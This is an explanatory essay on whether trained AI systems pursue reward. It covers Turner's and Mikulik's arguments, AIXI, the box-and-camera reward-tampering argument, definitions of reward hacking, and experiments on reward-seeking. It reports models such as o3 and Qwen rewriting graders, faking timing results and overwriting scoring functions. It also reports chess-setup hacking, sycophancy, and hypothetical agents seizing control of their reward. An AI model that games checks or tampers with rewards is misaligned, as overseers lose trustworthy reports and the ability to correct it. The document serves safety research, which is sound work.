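- find the blue doors and ignore the red objects,
- break down, for example by twitching or walking into walls, or
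- skillfully find the red object in every maze and never leave.

If we attribute goals to these systems, the first seeks doors and the last seeks red things. Yet both could have had the same reward function and earned the same return in every training maze. The difference between their goals must therefore lie in their policies, and we can't infer a system's goal from its reward function alone.

Mikulik also argues that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because reward normally affects the policy only through updates and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This conclusion is too strong. A person can work for a reputation after death, which they will never observe, and a network could likewise represent reward and plan for it without ever receiving it as an input. But the mechanism does show that a policy trained on reward doesn't automatically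 pursue it.

The essay's title uses "utility" for whatever goal a system pursues. Mikulik calls this a metaphor and says he isn't suggesting that we must model such systems as expected utility maximizers. He and his co-authors Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger call the training objective the *base objective* and the learned goal of a goal-directed system the *mesa-objective*.

This argument is not reassuring. Mikulik expects the learned goal to differ from the reward by default, because many goals produce the same behavior in training and a rough proxy for the reward is often easier to learn than the reward itself. Even if someone proved that a reward function was safe to maximize, developers would still have to find a way to make maximizing it the system's goal.

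### Turner's account of what reward does

Turner wants to show that reward is an unlikely goal, not just one of many possible goals. He calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The definition depends only on the system's choices, so a reward optimizer need not represent reward internally.

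Turner gives the example of a person who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its network is probably processing information about trash, bins and its own arm. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, for example a tendency to grab an object it has recognized as trash. Turner proposes replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

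Now suppose the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, the update would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner asks why the robot would want that. Its past updates strengthened computations about trash. Unless one of them strengthened a computation of the form "do this because it leads to an update", the robot has no motive to press the button.

The essay originally claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this claim in November 2022 as untrue of policy gradients in general, and now writes that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The update rule supports this weaker claim. How an update changes the internal reasoning behind an action is a separate empirical question.

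### Why the convergence theorems don't settle it

Some theorems in reinforcement learning seem to support the inference. They prove that certain algorithms *converge*, meaning that with enough computation or experience they arrive at a policy with the highest possible return. If seizing the button gives the highest return, such an algorithm ends up with a policy that seizes it.

Turner's example is *value iteration*, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from those of neighboring states. Suppose taking a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. The updates spread the high value state by state, from the one where the agent takes the drug back to the agent's current state. An agent following the resulting policy travels across the world to take the drug.

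Value iteration works from a complete description of the environment. Algorithms that learn from experience have to try actions instead, and the standard theorems that guarantee their results assume that they try every action in every state again and again. A robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to realistic systems "even a little".

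The average policy-gradient update can favor an action that the system almost never takes in training. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for tidying and would get 100 for pressing the button, but at first presses the button only once in a million runs. The average update favors the button because 100 outweighs 1. But a developer who trains the robot for 1,000 runs has only about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing even one press. If the robot never presses the button, every update it receives is for tidying.

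This argument depends on the robot not finding the button early. Turner accepts that if it presses the button by chance, the update makes further presses more likely. He advises keeping the button away from the system until it can predict what pressing it would do. So his conclusion is partly about which situations developers allow during training.

### Selecting for reward also selects for its companions

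Another defense of the inference is that training selects for policies with a high return, and a policy that aims at reward should get a high return. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that animals aim to spread their genes, since evolution selected for the spread of genes.

He also offers a more direct reply. Suppose that in training, a system gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object. Policies that aim at reward, at reaching the goal, or at touching red objects then all earn the same return, so selecting for reward does not favor the first over the other two.

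The reply works when reward and task coincide perfectly, but graders make mistakes. Suppose a test suite grades 100 programming tasks, and on five of them only an incorrect program passes. A policy that aims to solve every task as intended passes at most 95, while one that aims to pass the tests can pass all 100. Training then favors the policy that aims at reward. Some alignment researchers therefore expect a system that understands its situation well to end up choosing actions because they lead to reward.

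Even so, the higher score doesn't determine the learned goal. The policy could also get the extra five by learning to recognize that kind of task and treat it differently. Which of these a network learns depends on which is easier to reach from its current parameters, and we can't work that out from either argument from selection.

Turner adds that a system with other goals would have a reason to avoid the button. If the robot cares about putting trash away and understands that pressing the button would change what it cares about, it will predict that pressing it would lead to less trash being put away. He thinks this is why most people don't try to wirehead. The argument assumes that the robot has already acquired a stable goal about trash and is thinking ahead about its own training. Such a system might still seek power without wanting reward. Quintin Pope remarks that it would probably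 want control of the button, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse.

### Three claims that need different evidence

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner separates three claims. The first, about definitions, appears throughout his 2022 essay, but that essay lists only the second and third.

A system trained on reward does not by definition pursue reward. One counterexample is enough to prove this. The agent that ran past the coin had learned from reward but did not pursue it in the new levels.

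**In realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals.** Turner argued in 2022 that a utility function expresses how good outcomes are, while a reward function provides a schedule of updates. He pointed to reward shaping, and in 2023 gave the example of a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer first gives the dog a treat for lifting its front paws, but doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake.

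This describes many reward functions well, but not all. If a designer's preferences satisfy Bowling and colleagues' five axioms, she can choose rewards so that the return ranks whole runs exactly as she does. Those rewards then both represent her goal and scale the updates. Whether a reward function represents a goal depends on how the designer chose it. Any goal it does represent is the designer's, and the policy may have a different one.

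**Systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize their reward.** This is a prediction, which no definition can establish. The word "primarily" matters because in 2022 Turner expected generally intelligent systems to value reward, as some people value pleasure, but only as a secondary, weaker motive.

Someone can consistently accept the claim about definitions and reject the prediction, and Järviniemi comes close to doing so. He still thinks it was important to point out that training doesn't automatically make a system want reward, but he also considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

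### Planners, and networks that learn to plan

Turner's critics point out that some systems choose actions by their predicted reward. Planners are designed to do this, and many of the most impressive systems of the 2010s included a planning component. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a network that estimates how good a position is with a search procedure that uses these estimates to look ahead through possible moves.

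Some game-playing programs choose moves by searching ahead and using a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Their reward depends only on the result of the game, not on the margin of victory. These programs will sacrifice pieces or territory to secure a win when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. A program that had only learned to like capturing pieces wouldn't play like this. The more positions the search covers, the more it corrects mistakes in the network's estimates. With unlimited search, every line of play would reach the end of the game, and the program would choose its moves by the true result.

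The critics are right that "reward is not the optimization target" is a poor description of AlphaZero. A defender of Turner can answer that in practice the search stops long before the end of the game, so the program maximizes a learned estimate and not the reward. But that estimate is an imperfect forecast of the game's result, so the search still selects moves for the result they are expected to produce.

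Still, the example doesn't support the fear of wireheading. AlphaZero's model covers the board and the rules of the game but not the computer that records the result, so AlphaZero can't consider a plan to alter the record. "AlphaZero maximizes reward" means that it tries to win. A planner could plan to tamper with its reward only if its model included the machinery that delivers it.

In September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay addresses policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO (a popular variant that limits how far each update can move the policy). This substantially narrowed the essay's scope, since he had written in 2022 that he thought the key lessons also applied to the general case.

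Critics reply that even the restricted claim may not hold, because a policy-gradient algorithm can train a network that itself learns to track reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, only one of which pays. If the network gets no information about past rewards, it learns to choose the machine that paid during training. If the developers then freeze its parameters and swap the machines, it keeps choosing the wrong one.

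Now suppose the network receives a record of its recent rewards, and the machines are swapped often during training. It can learn to switch machines after a run of losses. It will keep doing this once its parameters are frozen, even though the training algorithm is the same as before. So even if an algorithm contains no plan to maximize reward, the network it trains may contain one.

This example refutes any general claim that policy gradients can't produce networks that act on reward. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because here getting the reward is the task. To test whether it is one, we would have to give it a choice between getting the reward and doing the task.

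### Is "objective" only a word?

Other alignment researchers agreed with much of Turner's essay but thought he had exaggerated how many people were making the mistake. Mikulik and his collaborators had already written at length that developers don't know how to make a system optimize a specified reward. In his footnotes, Turner credits Mikulik and mentions several alignment researchers who already understood the point.

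Some of them added that calling reward an "objective" was harmless. Suppose two researchers agree that reward affects a policy only through updates and that the learned goal may be something other than reward, but one calls the reward function an objective and the other refuses to. As long as they make the same predictions about what the robot will do with the button, they disagree only about a word.

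The choice of word can still mislead people who haven't learned the distinction, as seems to have happened to Turner and Järviniemi. Turner also advised researchers to stop looking for reward functions that are safe to maximize and to concentrate on how training shapes a network's reasoning. His critics answered that a better reward function is one of the few tools anyone has for shaping that reasoning. Both sides can accept the same account of how reward updates a network and still disagree about this advice, because its merit depends on how much better rewards improve a network's goals, which nobody has measured well.

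### The argument Turner withdrew

Turner argued in 2022 that for reward to become a system's main goal, the system would have to think about reward early in training, so that updates could strengthen those thoughts. But a system at that stage knows nothing about reward, and by the time it finds out, it will already have acquired other goals. People seem to develop this way, since they come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

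Turner withdrew this argument in 2025. Developers train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text before they use reinforcement learning, and that text includes discussions of reward, graders and AI systems that chase high scores. The model therefore already has the concept of reward at the first reinforcement learning update. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will score highly, and this earns it a higher reward, the update can strengthen that kind of reasoning. Turner had mentioned in the 2022 essay not having analyzed this case yet.

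The withdrawal removes a reason to think reward-directed goals are unlikely, without showing that they are likely. Turner now considers them more probable than he did in 2022, and gives two further reasons. Models may imitate the stereotype of a smart AI that always pursues reward, and it now seems easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer without such help. He would count himself wrong if a credible study found a system that, more than 70 percent of the time and across varied tasks, chose a higher reward signal over completing the task. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without having been instructed or specifically trained to maximize reward.

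### Systems that maximize reward by design

For some theoretical systems, the inference needs no defense, because the designer wrote the pursuit of reward into the definition. The best known is AIXI, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent receives an observation and a reward in every cycle, and its task is to maximize its utility, "defined as the sum of future rewards". In cycle k, it picks the action with the highest expected value of

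rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ

where m is the last cycle of its life. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The calculation is far too large for any real computer.

If AIXI comes to believe that it can control the source of its reward, it will do so whenever it expects to get more total reward that way. Turner agrees, writing that AIXI would kill its operators and wirehead forever unless its reward function were something like a constant. Whether real systems will resemble AIXI is an open question, and Turner knows of no reason to think that reinforcement learning approaches AIXI in the limit.

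In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) state the missing premise, that they think researchers will likely discover practical approximations to such agents. They review the arguments that an agent like AIXI would seek unlimited power to control its reward, then design an agent that wouldn't. Under a formal assumption, their agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, so it has no incentive to change that world. So even if a system cares only about reward, how dangerous it is depends on what it believes affects that reward.

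In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed changing the goal instead, by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Suppose a cleaning robot compares two plans. Tidying would earn a total reward of 10 and put ten pieces of trash in the bin. Tampering with the reward counter would bring the total to 1,000 and leave the trash on the floor.

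| Plan | Predicted sum of rewards | Predicted utility (pieces of trash in the bin) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tidy the room | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper with the counter | 1,000 | 0 |

Unlike a robot that maximizes reward, a robot that maximizes this utility tidies instead of tampering with the counter, because it evaluates both futures with its current utility function. That function gives no value to a large number on the counter.

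The design helps only if someone can write a suitable utility function. The robot can't observe the trash in the bin directly, and a badly written function might give the maximum score to a robot that puts a picture of a full bin in front of its camera. Dewey also described agents that are uncertain about the right utility function and learn about it from experience, but their designers still have to specify what counts as evidence. And if developers train a network instead of programming a planner, writing a utility function doesn't make it the network's goal, any more than writing a reward function does.

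Designs that don't use utility functions can also remove the incentive to tamper. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study when tampering is an instrumental goal for a reinforcement learning agent, meaning a way to achieve its other goals. They distinguish between changing the reward function and changing its input, and describe design principles that remove the incentive for each. For example, a planner that scores predicted futures with its current reward function gains nothing by replacing that function with a more generous one. Everitt and Hutter had earlier catalogued sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning, with ways to remove each type, in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). In this framework, a tendency to tamper results from particular designs.

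### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the most explicit argument for expecting reward tampering in a 2022 paper. Cohen and Hutter summarized it for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI system as its reward.

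The system's observations so far fit both the theory that the reward is the number on the box and the theory that it is the number the camera sees. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the interviewer describes this ambiguity about the source of reward as the center of the paper. The system can resolve the ambiguity by holding a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

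Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the system expects to run for another 1,000 steps, and it gives the camera theory only a 10 percent chance. If the camera theory is true, covering the box gains 0.4 per step, or 400 in total. If the box theory is true, covering the box for one step loses at most 0.6. The expected gain is 0.1 × 400 = 40, and the expected loss is at most 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the test is well worth it.

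The test confirms the camera theory. From then on, the system tries to ensure that the camera sees a 1 forever. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would always have a use for more energy, because it could always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people damage the camera. Given "a handful of plausible assumptions", they expect the same flaw in every reinforcement learner that can interfere with the signal it learns from.

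For this to go through, the system must:

- choose its actions by the long-run reward it predicts, and understand what an experiment could teach it,
- think of the camera theory, without a strong built-in bias toward the box theory,
- be able to test the theories cheaply, and
- have enough options to gain lasting control, and enough skill to defeat people who try to stop it.

Mikulik and Turner dispute that trained networks meet the condition of choosing actions by predicted reward. Cohen and his co-authors assume it for the agents they study, so their argument applies to advanced planners that maximize reward but doesn't establish that a given network is one. The argument also requires reward that extends over a long future. When a run ends with a single score for one response, even a model that wanted only that score couldn't raise it by controlling the grader next year.

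Bengio and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the claim that, under mild assumptions, the *optimal* policy tampers with its reward, and then discuss what a trained agent would plausibly do. But training compares policies only by what they do during training. If the developers made tampering impossible there, a policy that would tamper at the first opportunity can get exactly the same return as one that never would. We can't tell from a proof about the optimal policy which of the two the developers have. For that, we need to know that they built a planner with reward as its criterion, or find evidence that the network has learned to act like one.

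## Does "reward hacking" show that models want reward?

A trained network's behavior might show whether it pursues reward, which a proof about optimal policies can't do. AI models have rewritten the tests that grade them, copied answers out of grading programs and faked results. People call this "reward hacking", which suggests that the models did it to get reward. Reports of reward hacking don't establish that motive, because the phrase covers several kinds of behavior, and a model can show any of them without caring about reward.

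### A broad definition and a formal one

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used "reward hacking" broadly, for cases where the objective a designer writes down has an easy solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In the paper's example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess can close its eyes. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes along with clean offices, it can pour bleach down the drain.

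Amodei and colleagues also list physical tampering, which they call wireheading, as one of six ways in which reward hacking can arise. Some device has to compute every reward, and a system with enough freedom to act could interfere with that device. For example, a system that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts its score.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sometimes implies a motive, as when it says that once an agent has found an easy way to get high reward, "it won't be inclined to stop". The update rule can explain this without a motive, since the trick keeps earning reward and training therefore keeps making it more likely.

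Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the reward function the designers wrote (the *proxy*) with one that captures what they wanted (the *true* reward). The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is a policy's expected return under one function and J₂ its expected return under the other. So some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

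Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The proxy and the true reward are therefore a hackable pair. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen looks safer. As long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no plan can score higher than another on this proxy but lower on the true reward.

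That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. If it instead cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, its expected score is 0.5 on both, so the proxy rises while the true reward falls. Skalse and colleagues prove that if we allow all policies, including random ones, two reward functions can avoid this problem only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies.

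Nearly every imperfect reward function is therefore hackable in this sense, including those that nobody has used for training. Hackability is a relation between two functions over a set of policies, so it is not evidence of what a system wants.

Later work set a weaker requirement for a safe reward function. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, such as ordinary human driving, where higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the base policy.

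### Exploitation, gaming and tampering

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a March 2026 post, separates misspecified-reward exploitation from task gaming, two meanings that people often confuse. Reward tampering needs a separate name too.

**Misspecified-reward exploitation** happens when training reinforces behavior that the reward function scores highly but its designers did not want. In a well-known case, a system trained to race a boat in a video game learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of finishing the course. We can't diagnose this without knowing the reward function used in training.

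**Task gaming** happens when a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it, whatever training produced the habit. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives several examples. In one, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found the correct answer that the running grader had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. A reader can identify this as task gaming from just the task and a record of what o3 did.

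**Reward tampering** happens when a system changes the mechanism that computes or delivers its reward. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, in an environment with a loophole that let it overwrite the function scoring its answers. The model found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps. It eventually tried to overwrite the function in nearly all cases, even when its answer was correct and would have earned the reward anyway.

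One event can belong to more than one category. The Qwen model's tampering was also misspecified-reward exploitation, since training reinforced it. How an act is categorized also depends on its setting. On another METR task, o3 replaced the grader with a substitute that always reported a perfect score. This was task gaming, despite its resemblance to tampering, because the score wasn't a reward and no update followed.

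Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary "somewhat imprecise". If the description of the state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function can penalize them like any other bad result. Treating tampering as a separate category is still useful to engineers, because they can protect a scoring program without knowing how to write a better one.

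Replacing "reward hacking" with "specification gaming" doesn't remove the ambiguity. The March 2026 post uses the two phrases interchangeably. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reserves "reward hacking" for training and studies "specification gaming" in deployment. *EvilGenie* (2025) defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent, but it measures how finished coding products such as Codex and Claude Code cheat on a benchmark, which doesn't reward them in the technical sense.

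### A flawed reward without cheating

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, shows how a model can exploit a flawed reward without gaming a task. If the people who compare responses tend to prefer the one that praises their ideas, the reward model will score praise highly, and training will make the policy more flattering than its developers wanted. A user who asks for an opinion on a business plan hasn't set a test for the model to cheat on, and the model doesn't need to know that raters like praise. The March 2026 post gives a more trivial example, in which a reward model gives higher scores to responses with a word such as "genuinely" and the policy learns to overuse it.

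Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define specification gaming differently and include sycophancy. Their definition requires only that developers or users didn't intend the behavior and that some evaluation function scores it highly. This choice of definition affects what a measured rate of "gaming" includes.

### Cheating that nobody rewarded

Conversely, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, produced task gaming without reinforcing any answer that cheated. This case is less intuitive, because one would expect a model to learn to cheat only if training had rewarded cheating.

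They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems together with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, a program has to treat that input as a special case, which counted as a hack. The procedure had three steps:

1. The model wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, or it wouldn't be rewarded. Under this instruction, 28 percent of its solutions were hacks.
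2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining hacks. Another language model did the judging, and a manual check caught two or three hacks it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model on these honest solutions, with the instruction removed from the prompt.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers instead kept the instruction during training, the hack rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

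The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. In the filtered data, 50 percent of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. For the smallest-number problem, the model described a workaround for the faulty test, then wrote the correct function. Training reinforced the reasoning along with the answer. With the instruction gone, the model learned to reason about passing faulty tests without being asked to, and sometimes it then wrote code to pass them.

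The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked at high rates before the training. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on hidden statistical traces that only a copy of the same model would pick up.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that their method produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. A commenter objected that the ordinary training kept the instruction to hack, so the resulting model could have learned to hack only when told to. The comparison probably makes the effect look larger than it is.

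The labels were perfect only for the final answers. A grader who also objected to the reasoning would have rejected many of the examples. Nobody has reported what happens if the reasoning is left out. Azarbal and colleagues tested one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and say their procedure is "almost certainly not" why leading models cheat. Still, a single counterexample refutes the claim that models cheat only if they have been rewarded for cheating.

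Anthropic studied a model trained on documents that merely discuss reward hacking. The March 2026 post cites this work as a second case of task gaming without a misspecified reward. It also mentions speculation that accurately rewarding a model for solving hard problems teaches it to persist, which then leads it to cheat when a task is impossible.

### From cheating to a faulty reward

These results undermine the common inference that if a model cheats in a test, its training reward was faulty. METR comes close to making this inference. In a footnote, it points out that a model "doesn't receive any reward corresponding to its scores" on METR's evaluations, but says the cheating is evidence that the model learned to cheat in training to get higher reward, and that the habit carried over to similar tasks. The March 2026 post's author welcomed the clarification in a comment, but replied that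 METR's results don't fully support this explanation, since persistence learned from a sound reward could also lead a model to cheat.

The post's main example is *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), in which Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the setup on their own, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. According to the post, the paper explains specification gaming with examples of flawed training rewards, then demonstrates it with models that cheat on a task in their prompt. The paper doesn't examine any training. The post adds that Bondarenko and colleagues never explicitly equate cheating on a prompted task with exploiting a flawed training reward, but a reader could easily conclude that they had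 found a fault in the models' training objectives.

METR's explanation is still plausible, and some evidence favors it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the model gamed its tasks more often after the training, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on others, which is consistent with developers using many coding tasks in training. They also cite Anthropic, which attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing of tests partly to training that rewarded it.

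But the comparison can't distinguish exploits that training reinforced from cheating that comes from a general style of reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell which it is without access to the training environments and what the models did in them. Also, before training, the models were sometimes too weak to get far enough in a task to cheat.

### From cheating to a desire for reward

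Even if a flawed reward taught a model to cheat, the model doesn't necessarily want reward. In December 2025, Turner wrote that people kept asking him whether reward hacking had refuted his 2022 essay, which predicted that such systems wouldn't primarily pursue reward. He had nearly agreed, and had drafted a post conceding that part of the prediction was wrong, before he remembered that the essay wasn't about this kind of cheating.

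Turner distinguishes *reward optimization*, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, from *specification gaming*, in which it finds unintended ways to produce outputs that score highly. He thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming. He blames the word "reward" for the inference that models want reward, and argues that few would have drawn it if people had only ever said that models game specifications a lot.

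METR's findings rule out one innocent explanation, that the models misunderstand what people want. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fit the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real-world research.

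So o3 could recognize that it was cheating. It might have cheated to get a high score on the task, to appear successful, or to get reward, or it might have been following a habit from training. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a second set. One possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function in the second set.

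A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, according to Turner. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or imitating the way people describe AI systems. Or it may want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. In his essay, Turner argued against only the last of these possibilities.

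### When the categories merge

Commenters doubted that Turner's distinction between unintended solutions and attacks on the reward mechanism is so clear. One described a model that was supposed to make a program faster but instead overwrote the timer to show zero seconds, which could be seen as either. Another replied that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function rather than part of it, but agreed that there are probably borderline cases.

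Others thought the distinction mattered less than Turner supposed. One suggested that models like o3 do optimize for reward in a weak sense, because they seem to want to "solve the task" and they treat the task as something closer to what the grader measures than to what people intend. Such a model might become dangerous for similar reasons even if it never touched the reward counter. Another asked why it matters whether a model would seize the counter, given that a deployed model usually doesn't have one.

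Whether a model wants high marks on coding tasks or reward itself affects what we should expect it to do in new situations. If it wants high marks, it may behave well when nobody has set it a task, but a model that wants reward has a reason to influence whoever assigns the reward, on any task, if it expects more training.

The March 2026 post accepts a more basic objection. Suppose a model works out how its training grades it and cares about the grade. If it flatters the user because it expects the grader to like flattery, its sycophancy is also a way of cheating at the task of getting a high grade. Nobody wrote that task in the prompt, but the post concedes that this difference may not matter. For a reward-seeking model, then, exploiting a flawed reward and gaming a task are nearly the same thing.

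The post's author knew of no such model at the time and argues against merging the terms in advance, because that would build a disputed assumption into the vocabulary. Experiments on whether models tamper with rewards or respond to beliefs about their grader can test the assumption only if the terms don't already presuppose it.

### Different faults need different repairs

If training reinforces the wrong behavior, the obvious remedy is a better reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it couldn't detect unnecessary ones. A model trained with it cited eight features where three were enough. With an exact grader, the average true score on unseen cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87 in 150 training steps.

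Exact graders are rare, and developers may not notice that theirs is flawed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that rising rewards can hide a growing share of hacks. It also proves that if the flawed grader is the only source of feedback, nobody can tell from a training run's records which answers are correct, so someone has to check answers independently. When developers catch a hack, METR recommends fixing the scoring function rather than punishing the model, because a penalty for detected cheating also rewards cheating that escapes detection.

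A better reward may not help if the cheating came from something other than the reward, as it did in the perfect-labels experiment. Developers then have to change what the model generalizes from its training. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses that experiment. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, and is then trained on them as if the prompt had permitted it. This reduced special-casing of tests and overwriting of evaluation functions. It also reduced sycophancy, so the method can work even while the reward is still flawed.

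Instructions in the prompt can also reduce task gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a task whose description was missing, and many made up an answer. When the prompt allowed them to skip impossible tasks, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7 percent. A similar option worked less well on coding problems with a faulty test.

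To protect the reward mechanism from tampering, Amodei and colleagues suggest isolating the system from its reward signal and formally verifying parts of the code. Moving the scoring function out of the Qwen model's reach would have closed its loophole, but it would not stop a chatbot from flattering users, because the chatbot earns that reward through the intended channel. If a system really did want reward, isolation would block one way of getting it without removing the desire. Amodei and colleagues therefore also propose trip wires, which are weaknesses left in deliberately to reveal whether a system will exploit them, though they warn that a sufficiently capable system might recognize and avoid them.

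## What have experiments found about models that pursue reward?

One model might write code that does what the user asked for, while another writes whatever it predicts the grading tests will accept. As long as the tests accept only correct programs, both models submit the same work, and training reinforces both equally. More training tasks don't distinguish them, because a model that predicts its grader well earns full reward on those too. A flawed test might distinguish them, but a model can also exploit the flaw out of habit, without caring about reward.

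Reading what a model writes before it answers helps only a little in judging whether it pursues reward. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote a version of the reasoning model o3 deciding how to answer "to maximize final reward". They add that it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so we can't tell from the word alone what the model is after. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of o3 on tasks meant to bring out such behavior. The models reasoned about a grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

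Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be the program that assigns reward in training, the scorer of a later test, or a monitor that watches a deployed model. So a deployed model can be reward-seeking in this sense even if it receives no reward.

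### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model follows its grader, it should behave differently when its beliefs about the grader change. To change those beliefs, Højmark and colleagues use *synthetic document finetuning*, in which another language model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as fact, and the model under study trains on them. Afterwards, the model tends to answer questions and act as if the claim were true, even though the test prompt never mentions the claim. The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers, and never show an AI model acting on that information, because the model under study could then copy those actions.

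Most of the claims concern programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list with a loop or a one-line *comprehension*. These choices don't affect whether a program works, so a model has little reason to choose one option over another except that somebody else prefers it.

Early versions of the experiment changed one belief at a time and failed. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader prefers might assume that users prefer it too.

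Højmark and colleagues therefore put two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (share of programs with comprehensions in the first copy) − (share in the second copy)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows its users has a negative gap. A fixed habit of writing comprehensions produces a gap of zero, even if reward in training created the habit. The method can therefore distinguish a habit formed through reward from behavior that still depends on what the model thinks the grader wants.

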